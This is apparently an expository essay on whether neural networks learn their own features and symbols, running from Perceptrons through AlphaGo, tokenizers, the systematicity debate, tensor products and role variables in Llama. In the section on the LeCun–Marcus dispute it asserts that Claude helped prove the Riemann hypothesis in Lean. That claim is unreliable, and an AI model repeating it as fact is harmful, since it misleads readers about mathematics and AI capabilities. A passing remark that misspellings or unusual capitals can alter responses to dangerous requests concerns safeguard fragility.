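Cardon and colleagues argue that human effort moved from designing features to designing architectures. Somebody has to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between units and the measure of success, often by trial and error. Programs can now search for some of these settings, but a person still defines the options.

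### How the field changed sides

The decline of neural networks is usually attributed to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a perceptron can compute. In its best-known example, a single unit cannot compute "one or the other but not both". Suppose that a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, where each input is 0 or 1. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ is at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. Because θ is at least 0, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

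One hidden layer removes this limit. Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not help in general, but they presented this as a judgement they had not proved. At the time, there was no widely known way to train the extra layers.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined the proofs and arguments on both sides as a sociologist of science. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argued that this interpretation came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, which had its own system for allocating resources and needed legitimacy. The proofs left room for other conclusions, such as that researchers should look for a way to train networks with more layers. Researchers rewrote the official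 history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Papert also objected to the standard story, writing in *One AI or Many?*, available on Daily Papert, that it had the air of a fairy tale with himself as one of the characters. Still, the mathematics was correct, and given the computers of 1969, it was reasonable to doubt that larger networks would work. Olazaran explains persuasively why researchers treated the question as closed, but he does not show that they would have succeeded much sooner if they had kept an open mind.

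Cardon and colleagues used citations to measure the field's changes of direction. They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 106,278 "connectionist" (neural network) publications using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 symbolic ones using terms such as "expert system" and "LISP". They then compared how often researchers cited each group between 1935 and 2005. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s. The team also mapped the 100 authors cited most in articles on "artificial intelligence", linking those who appeared together in reference lists. An algorithm for finding communities split the map into two groups, one with Minsky, Newell and Simon and the other with Hinton and Rumelhart.

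According to a study that Cardon and colleagues cite, a small group of symbolic AI researchers at a few universities received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and ARPA, a defence research agency, spent on AI between 1964 and 1974.

The interviews fit the citations less well. Researchers recalled the years from 1995 to 2007 as a "colossal winter" for neural networks, when conferences rejected papers about them and hardly anyone could get the networks to work. A common complaint was that training might settle on a mediocre solution, whereas rival methods were guaranteed to find the best solution of their kind. Yet neural networks lead the citation chart throughout this period, probably because the search covered every discipline, including engineering, where small networks were a practical tool, while the interviewees were talking about a few competitive conferences. The chart is therefore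 good evidence that symbolic AI lost ground in the 1990s, but it doesn't reliably show when AI researchers came to trust learned features.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's designers removed supplied knowledge step by step from their programs for Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing against itself. Its input was 48 grids. Some showed where the stones were, and others gave facts that experts care about, such as how many empty points a group of stones touched and whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a zigzag chase across the board. Including these extra facts raised the share of expert moves the network predicted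 from 55.7% to 57.0%, and small gains in prediction made a larger difference to playing strength. AlphaGo also used hand-designed patterns to play out games quickly to the end.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. Its 17 input grids showed only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee. Its designers had also improved the network, so for comparison they trained a network of the new design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, one of the first things human beginners learn, surprisingly late.

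As described earlier, MuZero also had to learn the consequences of moves. But the game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the identity of the winner.

| Program | Supplied | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, expert features, tree search | Which moves are promising, who is winning |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, the board's symmetries, tree search | The same, from self-play alone |
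| MuZero | Observations, possible actions, results, tree search | The same, plus what each move leads to |

*Tree search*, which appears in every row, means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. The designers also chose each network's architecture.

### Sutton's argument and Marcus's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), drew a general conclusion from such cases in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes their work. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can exploit it win in the long run, and he named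 two, search and learning. He recommended that researchers build in only the methods for discovering things, since the contents of minds are too complicated to write down.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had already disputed the premise in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and his argument applies equally to Sutton's essay. DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero as learning from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that the system did not learn tree search, because people had programmed it in, along with a convolutional structure suited to a board on which the same pattern can appear anywhere. He concluded that AI needs more built-in structure, for example to represent objects, places and causes. In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the related objection that designing a network's architecture for a particular problem also supplies human knowledge.

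Sutton can accept much of this. He counted search among the methods to build in, and mentioned convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems kept. Both agree that designers must supply something, but they disagree about whether it should include specific knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist when we stop looking at them.

Later work on images supports Sutton, with a qualification. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which drops most of the assumptions built into convolution. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in assumptions had substituted for data when data were scarce. MuZero provides similar evidence about rules, because it learned what AlphaGo Zero had been given. But neither system shows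 that learning can replace search. The Vision Transformer also still received each image in squares of 16 × 16 pixels, a size its designers fixed before training.

### The tokens of a language model

Language models usually receive text in pieces too. A separate program, the *tokenizer*, cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list often has tens of thousands of entries or more. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that the tokenizer determines the form of the data before the model receives any.

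People rarely write the list by hand. The most common method, *byte-pair encoding*, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often. In the text "the cat sat on the mat", the most frequent pair is a + t, which occurs three times, so "at" becomes a token. The method then merges t + h into "th", and th + e into "the". No remaining pair occurs twice, so the process stops.

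The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) explains that this method does not look for the longest token that fits. "Then" becomes "the" + "n", but "bathe" becomes "b" + "at" + "h" + "e", because the first merge joins the "t" to the "a" before "the" can form.

Byte-pair encoding resembles the programs that invent a symbol whenever doing so shortens their theory. However, it uses only how often characters occur together, and it finishes before the network starts learning, so the network cannot improve the division of "bathe". A person also chooses the size of the list and usually sets the tokenizer to split the text at spaces first. *Prosodic Structure* notes that the spaces in ordinary spelling give a model its word boundaries "for free", whereas a recording of continuous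 speech would not.

The choice of tokenizer even affects how researchers compare models. A common measure is *bits per byte*, where a byte is the unit in which computers store text, enough for one English letter. A lower score means that the model finds the text easier to predict:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \text{bits per token}$$

A model's score in bits per byte can depend on its tokenizer, although many papers say the measure is independent of it. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this with untrained models that gave every token the same probability. A model that reads single bytes has 256 possible tokens, so it needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. A model with 65,536 possible tokens, averaging four bytes each, needs 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. Its score is twice as good, although neither model has learned anything. The best score for an untrained model came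 with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian.

### Learning where to divide the text

Several recent systems read bytes and determine where to divide them. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes a design they broadly share. An encoder reads the bytes, a boundary predictor groups them into chunks, a larger network processes the chunks, and a decoder turns the results back into bytes.

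The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which researchers at Meta introduced in December 2024, uses a small language model already trained to predict bytes to divide text into chunks. BLT starts a new chunk wherever the next byte is hard for that model to predict. In "elephant", for example, the last few letters are easier to predict than the first.

H-Net, which Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, learns the boundaries together with everything else. It compares the encoder's vectors for neighbouring bytes after applying learned transformations, and calculates the probability of a boundary:

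$$p_t = \frac{1 - \cos(q_t,\, k_{t-1})}{2}$$

Here q and k are the transformed vectors, and their cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.1, so the chunk continues. A cosine of −0.2 gives 0.6, which is above one half, so a new chunk begins. Training adjusts the transformations so that the chunks help predict the text. With equal computation and data, H-Net outperformed a model that used byte-pair encoding, and a version that grouped the chunks into larger chunks did better still. The designers still set a target for the average chunk length.

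Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, asked whether a model needs any of this machinery. They trained networks on bytes, without a boundary predictor, and compared them with networks of the same kind that used a list of 49,152 tokens. They then prompted a byte model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to copy a string of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, the model kept returning to a few positions near the ends of words, as if it had gathered information about each word there.

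A second experiment tested whether the model could work with only this gathered information. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over chunks of about four bytes, and made seven of its 28 layers use only the averages. Its performance hardly changed, but the token-based model became much worse when they did the same to it. This suggests that the first model had learned to treat stretches of text as units, though not necessarily these exact chunks, because a separate small model had chosen them.

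At a billion parameters, the byte models also scored 99.6% on tasks that involve the letters inside words, against 76.4% for the token-based models. A token-based model receives each token as one item, so it has to learn the token's spelling indirectly.

Which models predict text better depends on what the researchers hold equal. The byte models did better with the same number of parameters, but the token-based models did better with the same training computation, because a byte model has to process about four times as many items. These scores are in bits per byte, so Schaeffer and Koyejo's warning applies. The head start from a large vocabulary works against the byte models, so it cannot explain their success, but it may have contributed to the token-based models' success. Wang and colleagues also gave their byte models some help, including learned codes for common sequences of several bytes.

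Even bytes are a human invention. The usual standard for encoding text uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. The letters come from an analysis of speech that people worked out thousands of years ago.

### Text as a source of ready-made concepts

A language model that found all its own divisions would still learn from text, in which people have already sorted the world into things worth naming. For example, nobody has to give the model the concept of inflation in advance, because economists have already formed the concept, named it, and written millions of sentences about what raises and lowers it.

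Hinton compared words to the input units of his family-tree network because both stand for concepts but give very little indication of how to represent them internally. The unit for Colin identified him only as one particular person, and the network had to learn that he was young and English. Similarly, the word "apartment" looks nothing like "house", but a network can learn similar vectors for the two because people use them in similar contexts. The text already distinguishes an apartment from everything else by using a separate word for it, but the network learns how to represent that word during training.

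Text also supplies much more than Hinton's input did. It includes definitions, classifications and explanations, such as statements that whales are mammals and the reasons why. A model that represents whales as more like cows than like sharks may have inferred this from scattered facts about milk and lungs, or learned it from the many sentences that state it directly. We cannot determine which from the model's internal features alone.

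People also learn most of their concepts, such as "debt" and "acid", from others, so a model that learns them from text is in much the same position as a student. But somebody had to form each concept first. To test whether a language model could do that, researchers could train one only on text written before a particular concept existed. Chemists before 1770 did not know about oxygen, and many of them believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. A model trained only on their writings would have to form the concept of oxygen and give up that of phlogiston.

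## Whether learned features can do the work of symbols

FOIL's rule for aunts used variables, which any person could fill. *Variable binding* means attaching a particular item to an abstract role, so that one rule applies to any item. Hinton's network had no mechanism for this, and nothing in its design connected its input unit for Colin with its output unit for him. Since the 1980s, critics have argued that neural networks in general have this weakness. They say learned features may be good for recognising things, but reasoning also needs symbols that can take on any role.

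### The argument from systematicity

Fodor made this case with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from the observation that our abilities to think particular thoughts come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this *systematicity*, and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too, because it would be strange if we could teach an animal to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never teach it to choose the one in which the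 triangle is larger.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same symbols in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. If a neural network's representations have no such parts, it cannot explain systematicity. It might have both thoughts, but it could just as easily have only one.
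4. If its representations do have such parts, the network is only a way of building a symbol system, as a chip is a way of running a program.
5. Therefore neural networks are not an alternative to a symbolic theory of thought.

A designer could try to avoid the third premise by giving a network one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the one loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these two units would be no more closely related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle", so learning about one would not help the network with the other.

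Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to the fourth possibility, that a network could explain how a brain carries out symbolic processes without replacing them. People who study molecules, similarly, do not claim to have a new geology that dispenses with rocks. So the argument is not against learning. If a network learned its own symbols and its own way of combining them, Fodor and Pylyshyn could count that as support.

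### Binding names to roles with vectors

The third premise leaves open whether a network's representations can have parts. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) had described a way to give them parts without storing each part in a separate place, and he used it in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. This method, the *tensor product representation*, uses one vector for each item and another for each role. We bind an item to a role by multiplying every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector, and we represent a whole sentence by adding up the bindings.

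Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). Then "John loves Mary" is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{John as lover}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary as loved}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

(The verb is left out to keep the example small.) Four units can hold these four numbers, and every unit takes part in representing both people. If we swap the roles, "Mary loves John" comes out as

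$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences therefore have different representations. If we had just added the vectors for John and Mary, we would have got (4, 3) for both sentences and could not have told who loves whom.

We can also get the names back. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we multiply each row by the role vector (1, 1), add up the results and divide by 2. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. With the other role vector, (1, −1), the rows give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the result is (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The same procedure works for any name, including one whose vector we have just made up.

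Dividing by 2 works here because the two role vectors are at right angles and each has a squared length of 2. More generally, we can recover every item exactly as long as the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so if we add a third, the bindings interfere. Smolensky considered this an advantage over giving each role its own set of units, because the system gradually becomes less accurate as it fills up instead of suddenly running out of room.

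Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John is not really present in the sum. A written sentence contains the word "John", but the network contains only four activity levels, and those cause its behaviour. This objection seems too strong. A layer of weights can multiply by (1, 1) and add, so a later part of the network can respond to whoever fills the role of lover. If we replace John's binding with somebody else's, that response changes accordingly.

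The philosopher David Chalmers, a critic of hand-coded representations, thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument had a structural flaw. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, so they could not also conclude that networks in general lack systematic representations. Chalmers also trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by working directly on their compressed vectors, without first extracting the words.

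Fodor and McLaughlin argued more convincingly that being a network does not explain why a system is systematic, since a designer can build a network that uses tensor products but can just as easily build one that does not. But the same is true of a symbolic program, since a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" can only be the subject. Smolensky's method shows that vectors can do this part of the work of symbols. However, a person chose the roles in his examples, so they do not show whether training would produce anything similar.

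### Rules for words the learner has never met

In 1999 Gary Marcus and his colleagues published an experiment that became a standard test of whether a learner has variables. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* describes how seven-month-old infants listened to groups of three syllables that followed a pattern. Some heard ABA groups such as "li na li" and "ta la ta", and others heard patterns such as ABB. They then heard groups of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". According to *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, which reports a later replication attempt at several centres, the infants in the original study looked longer when the new syllables came in an unfamiliar order. They could not have relied on which syllables usually go together, because these syllables were new to the experiment. Marcus concluded that they had learned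 a rule about variables, namely that the third item is the same as the first.

It is still unclear how robust the effect is in infants. *ManyBabies 3* is another study that tested it in many laboratories. The argument about networks does not depend on the answer, because adults can certainly learn that the third item repeats the first and apply this rule to a word they have never heard.

Many networks of the 1990s could not extend a pattern to syllables absent from their training, because of the way backpropagation works. Suppose a network has one input unit and one output unit for each syllable. Backpropagation changes the weight on a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit sending the signal. The input unit for "wo" is never active during training, so its outgoing weights never change. The output unit for "wo" should always be off during training, so the network learns to keep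 it off. When the network then receives "wo fe", nothing it has learned leads it to output "wo".

Marcus gave a similar example with numbers. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, such as 0110 and 1010, which all end in 0. Given 1111, most people would answer 1111, but the network may answer 1110 because its last output unit has never had to be on. Both answers are consistent with the training examples. People prefer the rule "copy the number", while this network has an inductive bias towards treating each digit separately.

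The demonstration depends on how the network represents its input. If the units stood for sounds instead of whole syllables, "wo" would share units with syllables the network already knew. Some researchers built networks that passed the test in this and other ways, and the debate turned to whether the designers had included variables without calling them that.

### SCAN and practice at combining words

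In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested more modern networks on SCAN, a set of simple commands and the actions they call for. For example, "walk twice" means WALK WALK. When they divided the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks got nearly all the test commands right. In another experiment, the networks learned "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run and look". The networks then got only about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right, much like someone who had learned a language from Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

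Five years later Lake and Baroni got far better results by changing the training instead of adding symbols to the network. They used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many small learning tasks. Each task gave the words new meanings, so the network had to infer them from a few examples and combine them correctly. On a test with invented words, people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and the two made similar mistakes. The network also handled the new combinations with "jump", but it still failed when the correct answers were longer than any in its training.

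Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that newer architectures did not solve the problem by themselves, even with perfectly systematic training data. Networks improved when their training rewarded combining familiar parts in new ways. In Lake and Baroni's experiments, people built that reward into the training by writing the grammar that generated the practice episodes.

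### The 2022 dispute between LeCun and Marcus

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that networks could learn to use symbols from experience. They agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but denied that its designers had to build in this ability. In their view, people invented symbols such as words and maps to coordinate what they do together, and each of us learns to use them. They admitted that the systems of the time were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. This is a failure of variable binding, since the system had the right properties but attached them to the wrong things. Browning and LeCun thought this problem could be overcome.

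Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), replied that "of course" symbol manipulation might be learnable, and that he had never claimed otherwise. He accused his critics of confusing how a system develops with how it works afterward. In his view, a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI. He also argued that something must be innate, because nothing can be learned without a built-in way of learning. This could be symbol manipulation itself or the means of acquiring it.

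By this point the two sides were closer than their tone suggested, since neither thought that symbols were useless or that a learner could start with nothing. They disagreed about how much to build in and how close existing systems were. Marcus thought that current deep learning systems could not reliably acquire symbol manipulation however much data they had. He cited Minerva, Google's mathematical language model, which struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. That assessment is now badly out of date, because Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, can manipulate symbols by any reasonable test of behaviour.

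d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) suggested in *Neurosymbolic AI* that once symbols emerge in a network, it may be more productive to compute with them symbolically than to have the network do everything. For example, if we know that a network has learned to add two handwritten digits, we would probably prefer to have an ordinary adding program do the sum, since it is exact and works for numbers of any size. Language models that write a program and then run it divide the work similarly.

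### Abstract roles inside Llama

Good behaviour alone cannot tell us whether a network has variables or some other means of getting the right answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, while it solved ABA and ABB problems. Each problem had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made from randomly chosen English tokens. An ABA problem might be:

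- lamp rope lamp
- fish tree fish
- gold wind …

The answer is "gold". Llama completed 95% of such problems correctly.

Llama is a *transformer*, a type of network with many layers that keeps a separate vector for each token in the text. Its *attention heads* let the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of heads solve the problem in turn:

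1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the tokens within an example. At the end of "lamp rope lamp", they detect that the third token matches the first, and they represent it mainly by its role, A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, collect the roles from the ends of the two complete examples and predict that the next token will also have role A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token that has role A in the unfinished example, which is "gold".

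Ordinary programs do something similar to the last step whenever they look up the value of a variable.

To test this, Yang and colleagues needed to separate roles from words. They paired each ABA problem with an ABB problem made from the same words:

- rope lamp lamp
- tree fish fish
- wind gold …

Each complete example still ends in the same word as before, and the answer is still "gold". The researchers recorded the output of certain heads on the ABB problem and substituted it for the same heads' output on the ABA problem. This should make no difference if the heads represent only the word "lamp" or "fish", but if they represent role B, the model should move towards "wind", which is the wrong answer to both problems. A fairly small number of heads had this effect, which the researchers measured by how far the model's preference shifted from "gold" towards "wind". For example, if "wind"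 started 4 points behind "gold" and finished 2 points ahead, the effect would be 6.

They found the retrieval heads using a different pair of problems. Both problems had the same rule, but the two words in the unfinished example changed places, so the answer changed from "gold" to "wind". The heads that passed on this change were the ones that represented the answer itself.

A second kind of experiment tested whether the model needs these heads. As Yang and colleagues disabled more of the heads in any one of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the heads with the lowest scores in the first test, taken from the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much.

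Together these experiments are good evidence that Llama uses something like variables for this task, though the variables are not perfectly abstract. Across problems, the heads' outputs grouped mainly by role, but outputs with the same word were also somewhat alike, whereas a variable in a computer program carries no trace of its value's spelling or meaning. The substitution experiments also used only 20 problems, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain why it fails on the other 5%.

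### Training conditions that produce roles

Llama had learned from an enormous amount of text, and it was unclear whether its role variables came from that text or from the design of transformers. To find out, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Each network received one complete ABA or ABB example made of arbitrary tokens, followed by the first two tokens of another, and had to supply the last token. The standard network was a transformer with the same design as GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

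Li and Webb measured how far a network relied on roles by swapping one role for the other. They recorded its internal vector at the third token and averaged it over 1,000 ABA problems. They did the same for 1,000 ABB problems made from the same tokens. The tokens affect both averages equally, so the difference between the averages should contain only the role. Then they took a new ABA problem and changed the vector z at the third token, in every layer:

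$$z \leftarrow z - \bar{z}_{\text{ABA}} + \bar{z}_{\text{ABB}}$$

Nothing else about the problem changed. If a network would have completed "lamp rope lamp gold wind" with "gold" but now answered "wind", its answer had flipped. The *flip rate* is the proportion of problems in which the network gave exactly the answer the opposite rule requires.

| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
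|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The flip rate of zero in the first row shows only that the networks had not learned the task. They memorised the 200 examples and failed on new ones. That experiment used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and each example contains four different ones, so 200 examples cover at most 800 tokens, or 8% of the vocabulary. With 100,000 examples, each token occurs in about 40 of them on average.

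The other rows include networks that solved new problems without relying much on roles. Networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules generalised to new problems but had a flip rate of only 5%. With ten rules, the flip rate was 95%, but those rules were also longer patterns, such as ABCBA, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

The last row comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Li and Webb made some tokens appear only in role A during training and others only in role B, as if John were always the lover and never the one loved. When they did this to every token, the networks could succeed by learning which tokens belonged to which role, and they solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that every token was in a role it had never had before. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but networks with a much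 larger vocabulary succeeded. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the design does not guarantee systematicity, but networks of the same design can acquire it through training, depending on the data.

Some networks also developed roles late. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after the networks had begun to answer correctly. In one comparison with 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as learning to answer correctly. A much smaller transformer had no such delay. It took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it first did. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger network used. So a network's size can matter as well as the variety of its data.

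Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, such as its separate ways of selecting information and passing it on. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network with no attention heads, which received all the tokens at once. It reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed roughly twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task. They concluded that the diversity of the data, not the architecture, is the main cause of these mechanisms.

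This conclusion needs some qualification, because all of Li and Webb's networks, including the perceptrons, started from the same vector for a token wherever it appeared in a problem and used those vectors again to score the possible answers. If such a network learns to pass the vector for "gold" through to its output, it can answer "gold" without separately learning to produce that word. The networks that failed Marcus's test lacked this connection between input and output. Li and Webb never removed it, so their experiments do not show that a network could do without it. The evidence from the perceptrons is also less specific. A perceptron does not keep a separate vector for each position, so Li and Webb had to change its entire hidden layer, and they say that how it implements the roles remains open.

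Li and Webb's transformers also applied the rule differently from Llama. They had symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups of heads. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in different parts of the final vector, one for each role. Over the next several layers, they rotated these parts if the rule required it, so that the right token ended up where the network reads out its answer. Li and Webb confirmed the change with a simple classifier trained on ABA problems and tested on ABB problems. In the first five of the twelve layers, it picked out a token by its role, and in the last five it picked out the correct answer. They suspect that a network needs more varied rules to develop Llama's other heads, but they have not tested this.

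The results were similar on a second task, linking names to properties. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". Both transformers and perceptrons learned to mark each name and its property with a shared label that did not depend on the words, and swapping the labels changed the answer as expected. When every token appeared in only one role during training, the flip rate for this task fell from 100% to 44%.

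### Tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky originally asked whether a network could represent symbolic structure in vectors. Nearly four decades later, he and others tested whether ordinary networks do so without being designed to. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, began with networks trained to reverse lists of letters, such as turning QMZ into ZMQ. One half of each network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half, the decoder, writes out the answer. The researchers fitted a tensor-product formula to these vectors, then replaced the encoder with it. If the decoder still gave the right answer, the formula had captured the information the decoder needed.

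This worked for at least 99.98% of the test lists in all ten networks when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. A formula that ignored the letters' order did badly. But such a formula worked well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. This suggests that the ten networks represented order because their task required it.

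The researchers also found tensor-product structure in seven large language models, mostly using the vectors at the full stops that end lists and sentences. When they changed the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model responded as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer. The formula also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to. For example, when "scientist" was never the subject of the sentences used for fitting, the formula still correctly predicted the vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is harder to explain if the model stores "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated features.

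However, the researchers supplied the roles by guessing which ones a network might use and then checking how well the guess fitted. A formula with more roles than the network uses can also fit well, because the extra distinctions can go unused. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that the vectors have this general kind of structure. They do not claim to know exactly which roles the networks use or how the networks compute the vectors.

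### Symbols implemented or symbols approximated

Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that all this supports their fourth premise: the networks succeed because they have learned to implement symbols. McCoy and colleagues lean in this direction, arguing that symbolic structure must be important for intelligence if even systems that start without it learn it.

The main evidence that human minds work with symbols was that people can combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy and Webb, argue that if neural networks can do these things too, the evidence no longer favours a symbolic mechanism. They suggest that symbol systems such as grammar and logic may instead describe the problems a mind has to solve, while something more like a neural network solves them approximately. Some of the mistakes language models make fit this view. Unusual capital letters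 or a misspelling can change how a model responds to a dangerous request, which would not happen if the model followed a rule about the request's meaning. People do not follow rules perfectly either. Like models, they find it harder to judge whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

The choice between these views depends partly on how exact a system must be to count as symbolic. Llama's roles keep some trace of the words that fill them, which counts against calling them symbols in Newell and Simon's strict sense. But swapping the roles changes the answer in the way a symbolic account predicts, which would be hard to explain if the model relied only on which words tend to occur together.

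Marcus's point about efficiency still has some force. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child encounters between 10 million and 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions of tokens. Models trained on as little language as a child encounters are much less capable. This suggests that people start with useful biases that the networks lack, although it does not show that those biases are symbols.

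The experiments show that a network can learn simple role variables that nobody programmed into it, but the tasks are narrow. In the ABA and ABB problems, the answer depends only on whether two tokens are the same, and the tokens arrive already separated. The training examples also come from rules a person wrote, with every irrelevant regularity removed. A scientist who wants to explain a disease has to decide what to treat as an item and which relations matter before looking for a rule. Neither the ABA problems nor the lists of letters test that ability.

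## Why causal reasoning depends on the choice of variables

A scientist who wants to model the causes of a disease has to choose variables first, because a structural causal model begins with a list of them. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call the variables and their possible values the model's "signature". They define the equations and the allowed interventions only after the signature, so interventions and counterfactuals are undefined until someone has listed the variables.

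The arrows in a causal graph depend on which variables it includes. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. A graph with only smoking and cancer has an arrow from smoking to cancer. If we add tar, a path through tar replaces that arrow. Both graphs are correct, so "direct cause" only makes sense relative to a particular set of variables.

### Assumptions about arrows and assumptions about variables

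Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, holds that causal conclusions always need causal assumptions that go beyond the data. The earlier model with X := U_X and Y := 3X + U_Y shows why. Compare it with a model in which the influence runs the other way:

$$Y := V_Y \qquad\qquad X := 0.3\,Y + V_X$$

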